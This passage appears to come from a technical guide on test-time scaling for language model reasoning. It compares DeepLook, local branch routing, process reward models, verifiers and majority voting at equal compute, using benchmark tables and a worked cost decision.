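| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 86.4% | 86.7% | 16 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 73.3% | 24 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 83.3% | 29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, BRUMO 2025 | 87.1% | 87.8% | 96.7% | 16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 11 |

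The last column shows that DeepLook used as many tokens as 11 to 31 complete chains across all 16 combinations, but the comparison includes no majority vote of that size. Majority voting often improves little after the first few dozen samples, so a vote among 20 chains might achieve much of the same saving. A builder should test that vote before adopting DeepLook.

The evidence that the trigger detects real problems in the reasoning is also weaker than it looks. With eight values, the 10th percentile normally lies between the lowest and the second lowest, so a segment counts as uncertain when it is the least confident of the last eight. If confidence varied at random, that would happen about once every eight segments. The DeepSeek model's average chain on AIME 2025 has about 51 segments, so chance alone would give about six triggers. In a version that allowed up to ten branching rounds, the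 observed average was 5.5.

The team's main evidence for the trigger is that wrong chains have more uncertain segments than right ones. For Qwen3-32B, wrong chains averaged 11.6 uncertain segments and right ones averaged 5.7. The first uncertain segment came 24% of the way through wrong chains and 41% of the way through right ones. Both differences could come from chain length. A chain twice as long has about twice as many chances to trigger, and a segment that starts after the same number of tokens is half as far through it. Mallappa found this kind of problem with DeepConf's scores, so the trigger needs a test against branching at random points.

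More branching did not improve accuracy. Raising the branching limit from two rounds to eight left accuracy on AIME 2025 at 83.3%, while token use rose 2.4 times. When side branches could trigger their own branching, Qwen3-32B solved one fewer problem on each of two competitions with about the same token use.

Outside mathematics, DeepLook lost its advantage. On graduate-level science questions, DeepLook scored 64.6% and DeepConf 71.7% with the DeepSeek model, and 72.7% and 73.0% respectively with Qwen3-32B. Yang and colleagues attribute this to branches in which the model generates a false fact with high confidence and then builds on it consistently, which gives the branch a high lookahead confidence.

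An external value model could replace lookahead confidence in step 4. It could score the alternatives after their first 512 tokens, which would make the extension unnecessary and save about 24% of DeepLook's generated tokens. It might also catch some confident mistakes if its training data included similar ones. This combination follows from the division of labour above, but the DeepLook experiments did not include it, so its benefit is still an inference.

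### Local branch routing

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Trainable Language Model Test-Time Scaling via Local Branch Routing*, take nearly the opposite approach. Their method branches at every token, looks only one or two tokens ahead, and trains a small network, the *router*, to choose. In the simpler version:

1. The generator samples three candidates for the next token.
2. It processes each one, which produces a hidden state for each candidate.
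3. The router compares the three hidden states and picks a candidate.
4. The system keeps that token, discards the others and repeats.

The two-token version also samples three continuations of each candidate before the router chooses.

A candidate token's hidden state can contain information that was not available before the model processed that token. In a synthetic graph path-finding task, routing reached the right target 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.4% for ordinary generation. The router learns from final answers through reinforcement learning that also updates the generator, so it works somewhat like an internal value model for sibling candidates. A version that scored each candidate separately did worse than one that compared them.

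These are the accuracies of single answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7% | 71.6% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 17.2% | 74.1% | 44.7% |
| Routing, one token ahead | 23.9% | 83.1% | 57.3% |
| Routing, two tokens ahead | 28.0% | 85.6% | 61.3% |

The gains are large, but the experiment capped answers at 4,096 tokens. Reasoning models of this kind often need far more on competition problems, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish sooner. Routing also uses more computation per answer, because for each token it keeps, the generator processes three candidates in the one-token version and up to nine in the two-token version. A vote among three ordinary answers would be a useful comparison for the one-token version.

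Yin and colleagues name short lookahead as the main limitation of routing. With two tokens of lookahead, a router can catch a wrong digit or sign, but it has little evidence about whether a whole approach to a problem will work. DeepLook tries to judge that from about a thousand tokens. Routing also requires retraining the generator on problems with known answers, while DeepLook runs on an unchanged model and needs only the probabilities of the model's 20 most likely tokens.

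## Deciding whether the extra model is worth its cost

A second model is worth adding only if it fixes mistakes that an easier change would not. Before training one, a builder can ask whether a program could check the answers, and then measure how many mistakes better selection could fix. Both steps take little effort, and either can be enough to decide.

### When a program can check the answer

An exact check is a program that tests whether a finished answer meets a fixed condition. Lean checks every step of a formal proof, unit tests run a program on known cases, and a database returns the result of a query. If the check covers everything that matters, the system can generate answers until one passes, so it needs neither the scorer nor the vote to choose the final answer.

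Many checks cover only part of what matters. In *ThinkBooster*, Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B write GPU code for 100 tasks. Of the programs, 82 had valid syntax, 65 compiled and 26 gave correct results, so checking only that a program compiled would have let through 39 wrong ones. A database query can also run without error and still answer a different question from the one the user asked.

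Even a complete check rejects all failed attempts alike, so it doesn't show which one is worth continuing during a search.

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, searched for proofs without a value model. Their 7-billion-parameter prover writes a whole proof, the Lean proof checker finds the first error, and the system keeps the part before it as a prefix. A form of Monte Carlo tree search then chooses which prefix to continue, favouring those that have recently led to new proof states. With about 102,000 attempts per problem, this search proved 62.7% of a set of high-school-level problems, compared with 60.2% for independent attempts. With 3,200 attempts, the two did about equally well (55.0% and 54.9%). As a next step, the team suggested training a model to score incomplete proofs.

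Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, trained a value model for a similar choice. Their provers can repair a failed proof using Lean's error messages, and the value model helps choose whether to repair an earlier attempt or start again. These are the numbers of problems solved out of 660 from the Putnam, a university competition, with 256 attempts each:

| Method | 8B prover | 32B prover |
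|---|---|---|
| New proofs only | 16 | 44 |
| New proofs and repairs, chosen at random | 21 | 104 |
| New proofs and repairs, chosen with the value model | 25 | 110 |

Most of the gain came from learning to repair proofs. The value model helped the smaller prover solve four more problems and the larger one six more, but with 64 attempts it didn't help the larger prover solve any more. The value model took less than 0.1% of the running time but needed extra memory.

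Other provers guide their search differently. *BFS-Prover* (2025) ranks unfinished proofs by the generator's own token probabilities, and *Aristotle* (2025) uses the same model to write steps and to estimate their value. *VERITAS* (2026) has a critic score the partial proofs that Lean has accepted. An exact check removes the need for a scorer to judge finished proofs, but a builder still has to test whether a scorer would help guide the search.

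### Scoring the steps of tool-using agents

Agents that call tools have a partial check at every step, because an invalid call usually returns an error. But a valid call can still be the wrong one. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well scorers recognise such mistakes. Each of its 984 test cases contains the interaction so far, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. This is a sibling test, and guessing scores 50%.

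The cases come from four existing benchmarks. The table separates one of them, BFCL, because its results are unusual:

| Scorer | Average of all four | BFCL | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 50.9% | 53.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math scorer, 7B | 50.8% | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 49.4% | 30.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5 | 74.4% | 44.1% | 84.5% |
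| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.1% | 45.9% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tool use by reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 86.4% | 76.0% |

The scorers trained on mathematics scored close to chance, so a builder can't assume they will work for agents. The small tool-trained scorer had the highest average, but only because of BFCL, which supplied part of its training data. GPT-5 scored below chance on BFCL, even though it was one of three models that vetted the benchmark's labels. The BFCL cases may follow a labelling convention that a scorer has to learn. On the other three benchmarks, the two commercial models were clearly better.

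Models that scored higher on the benchmark also brought larger gains when the team used them to choose among eight attempts, and those that scored below 50% often made the results worse.

Adding a verifier can be worth the extra computation when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) tested agents that answer questions by searching for information. A majority vote among eight attempts scored 35.7%. Weighting the votes by a verifier's scores raised this to 45%, with only about 100 more tool calls.

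### Measuring the room for improvement

If no exact check exists, the builder can measure the most that a perfect scorer could add. This takes a set of problems with known answers and *N* sampled answers to each:

$$\text{room}=\text{share with at least one right answer}-\text{share where the majority vote is right}$$

In the 23-benchmark study by Cinquin and colleagues, at least one of eight answers was right on 79.8% of problems, and the majority vote was right on 71.4%. A scorer choosing among those answers could have improved on the majority vote by at most 8.4 points. The PRM reached 72.7%, a gain of 1.3 points, or about 15% of the possible improvement.

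Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. On a multiple-choice test with four options, eight random guesses include the right answer about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), so a large gap on such a test may come mostly from guesses that a scorer couldn't recognise as correct.

The limit also applies only to choosing among answers that already exist. A search generates different answers, so it can exceed the limit or lower it. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) reports a case where search lowered it, using a diffusion language model, which refines a text over several passes. Eight independent samples included a right answer 81.05% of the time, but eight candidates from a PRM-guided search did so only 67.3% of the time, so even a perfect choice among the guided candidates could not have made up the difference.

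When the vote has almost no room to improve, a scorer can only do harm. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of video question answering, found that verification sometimes significantly lowered accuracy when the vote was already near its ceiling. When seeing the candidate answers didn't help the verifier, having it answer the question itself was cheaper and more accurate. Verification remained worth considering only when the vote was below its ceiling and the verifier was clearly stronger than the generator and from a different model family.

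### What the second model costs

The number of scoring passes depends on the search. A scorer that reads each finished answer once processes as many tokens as the generator wrote. If it rereads the whole prefix after each step of a search, it processes 10.5 times as many tokens for an answer of 20 steps of equal length.

A separate scorer takes up the same amount of memory however often it is used. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter scorer takes 14 GB, which could otherwise hold the stored results of more chains running at once. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) avoids loading a separate scorer by adding a small output layer to the generator, so one model both writes and scores solutions. It also adds a short question about whether the solution is correct, and uses the scores to weight a vote.

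Pruning also makes the system less parallel. Independent samples can all run at the same time, but a search has to wait at the end of each round for the slowest continuation to finish and be scored. Four rounds per chain are tolerable, but hundreds can leave the hardware idle much of the time. A scorer that only weights finished answers adds one short delay at the end.

Training needs labelled data, but the amount varies widely. Value-Guided Search used 2.5 million labelled traces. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer for finished answers on 11,420 groups of responses, using a program to check the final answers. When the builder replaces the generator, the old scores may no longer predict the new generator's success, so the builder has to repeat the sibling test and possibly the training.

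### Comparing at equal compute

The compute used for scoring could instead go toward more samples, longer chains or a larger generator. A fair test gives each option the same amount of compute. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026), for example, allows every method the same number of arithmetic operations, and majority voting uses all of them to generate samples.

Montgomery and colleagues compared several ways to choose among 32 answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model:

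| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |

Scoring added only 2% to the compute, because the scorer was about a twentieth of the generator's size and processed only the final write-ups, without the long reasoning before them. That compute would not have been enough to generate one more sample, so the comparison with majority voting is fair. But the gain on each AIME was less than one problem out of 30, and the scores were useful there only when combined with a vote.

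A verifier that wrote out its reasoning needed far more compute. Checking each of the 32 answers once took about 50% more compute than writing them, so the whole procedure used as much as a majority vote among 82 answers. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) made a similar comparison at equal compute and, according to Montgomery and colleagues, found that such verifiers needed up to eight times the compute to match a majority vote.

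The measured compute also depends on which tokens are counted. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a verifier wrote as many tokens per problem as about 8 sampled solutions, or the equivalent of 19 solutions when the tokens it read are included. The verifier certified 105 answers, of which 92 were correct (87.6%). Accepting an answer only when eight samples agreed gave 29 correct answers out of 35 (82.9%), but 35 cases are too few to establish a difference in accuracy.

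A stronger checker can still be worth its cost. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) calls a checker only when the samples disagree. On three benchmarks, one call added 3.5 to 5.9 points, while a fourth sample added 0.6 to 1.4. But the paper counts solver and checker tokens equally, and a stronger model usually costs more per token. A builder needs to compare this setup with using the stronger model to solve the problem.

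A larger generator can be a better choice than an external value model. In the Value-Guided Search results, search with the 7-billion-parameter generator scored 56.4%, while majority voting with the 14-billion-parameter generator scored 59.6% without a scorer. Both used about the same generation compute, if the two models' chains are equally long.

If a search is one of the options, its settings need testing too. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) kept the number of chains multiplied by the number of candidates per step at 36. The method usually did best with six to nine chains, which leaves four to six candidates per step. Fewer chains weakened the final vote, while more chains left the scorer too few candidates to choose from.

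### ThinkBooster's comparison of scorers and search methods

Most papers test one method with their own models and settings. Smirnov and colleagues compared several scorers and search methods under one protocol, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the process reward model (PRM) throughout, and counted the operations of both the generator and the scorer. One of the methods, MUR, produces alternatives only for steps where the generator is uncertain.

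These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which writes short solutions. The last column gives total compute over the three benchmarks relative to a single answer:

| Method | Scorer | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Gaokao 2023 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | – | 83.2% | 39.3% | 68.6% | 1 |
| Majority vote among 8 | – | 86.4% | 44.7% | 72.4% | 7 |
| Best-of-8 | Perplexity | 86.0% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 8 |
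| Best-of-8 | PRM | 87.4% | 45.9% | 74.4% | 17 |
| MUR | Perplexity | 84.5% | 40.3% | 68.6% | 11 |
| MUR | PRM | 84.0% | 42.7% | 70.6% | 39 |
| Beam search | Perplexity | 84.6% | 42.2% | 70.4% | 73 |
| Beam search | ReProbe | 85.0% | 41.8% | 72.2% | 69 |
| Beam search | PRM | 87.2% | 47.6% | 75.6% | 350 |

The PRM was the best scorer for both best-of-8 and beam search. Without it, beam search did no better than majority voting, so search did need an external value model on these problems. But PRM-guided beam search beat majority voting by only 2.3 points on average and used 49 times as much compute.

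Some of that compute is avoidable, since the count assumes that the PRM rereads the prefix at every step. The search kept five prefixes and wrote eight continuations of each, which is roughly 40 answers' worth of text. Even if all earlier results were stored and reused, writing and scoring that text would take about 80 times the compute of a single answer. Best-of-8 with the PRM beat the vote by 1.4 points, but it used as much compute as a vote among about 19 answers, which the team did not test. The comparison also favored the scorers because the team tuned the settings for each one, while a majority vote has none to tune.

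With Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, the PRM brought no such gain in mathematics. The compute column covers the two AIME contests:

| Method | Scorer | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Compute | HumanEval+ (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | – | 75.6% | 64.4% | 1 | 79.3% |
| Longer chain | – | 78.9% | 66.7% | 4 | 80.3% |
| Majority vote among 8 | – | 82.2% | 73.3% | 7 | – |
| Best-of-8 | Perplexity | 72.2% | 68.9% | 8 | 80.9% |
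| Best-of-8 | PRM | 81.1% | 74.4% | 10 | 80.9% |
| MUR | Entropy | 74.4% | 65.6% | 52 | 88.8% |
| Beam search | Perplexity | 72.2% | 64.4% | 110 | 81.9% |
| Beam search | PRM | 71.1% | 66.7% | 470 | 84.8% |

Best-of-8 with the PRM averaged 77.8% on AIME, the same as the majority vote. Beam search with the PRM averaged 68.9%, slightly less than a single answer, while using 470 times the compute. Making the model reason for longer gained 2.8 points, while the vote gained 7.8 with about twice the compute of the longer chain.

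The comparison may not have been a fair test of the PRM. Judging by the compute figures, the PRM processed about 3,900 tokens of each AIME chain in best-of-8, while the chains averaged about 15,100 tokens over the two contests. It probably scored only part of the reasoning, and it had not been trained on chains of this kind.

On code, the best method used entropy, which fits the idea that the PRM's mathematical training didn't transfer well. But compared with a single answer, MUR took 72 times the compute for its 9.5-point gain, and best-of-8 took only about 7 times. Best-of-*N* with a budget similar to MUR's, or with programs chosen by running tests, would be a stronger comparison.

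### A worked decision

Suppose a builder has a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and enough compute for 64 samples per question. The questions have numerical answers, so the system can count how many samples give each answer, but no program can check the answers once the system is deployed. All the accuracy figures below are assumptions.

The builder samples 64 chains of 12,000 tokens for each of 1,000 test problems with known answers. The majority vote is right on 62% of the problems, and at least one chain is right on 80%, so a perfect scorer would add 18 points. If a real scorer recovers 15% of that gap, as in the 23-benchmark study, the gain will be about 2.7 points. Doubling the number of chains to 128 raises the majority vote to only 62.4%, so a scorer is worth trying instead.

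Next, the builder compares the options at equal compute. The budget is 64 × 7 = 448 units, where one unit is a billion parameters processing one chain. Each chain takes 8.5 units if a 1.5-billion-parameter value model also reads it, so the budget allows 52 chains. With a 7-billion-parameter PRM, each chain takes 14 units, and the budget allows 32.

| Option | Chains | Assumed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
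| Majority vote | 64 | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, chains twice as long | 32 | 62.5% |
| Majority vote, 14B generator | 32 | 63.0% |
| Vote weighted by a 7B PRM | 32 | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by a 1.5B value model | 52 | 64.5% |
| Block search with the 1.5B value model, then a weighted vote | 52 | 65.0% |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. If one method is right and the other wrong on 8% of the 1,000 problems, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.9 points (√(0.08/1,000)). The weighted vote's 2.5-point lead over the plain vote is therefore probably real, but the search's further half-point gain could easily be noise.

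The value model takes 3 GB of memory, but training it is the larger requirement. If one GPU generates 2,000 tokens a second, generating 64 chains for one question takes 384 seconds, or about 0.11 GPU-hours. Training the value model for 3,000 GPU-hours, similar to Value-Guided Search, would therefore use as much computation as answering about 28,000 questions. The builder expects to answer a million questions before changing the generator, so training adds less than 3% to the total computation.

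On these figures, the builder should use the small value model to weight the votes on finished answers and leave out the search, which would add delays for no clear gain. This choice would change if search beat the weighted vote by about two points on the same problems, which would be more than twice the standard error. If the 14-billion-parameter generator reached 64.5% with a plain vote, the builder could do without the value model, provided the larger generator fits in memory.
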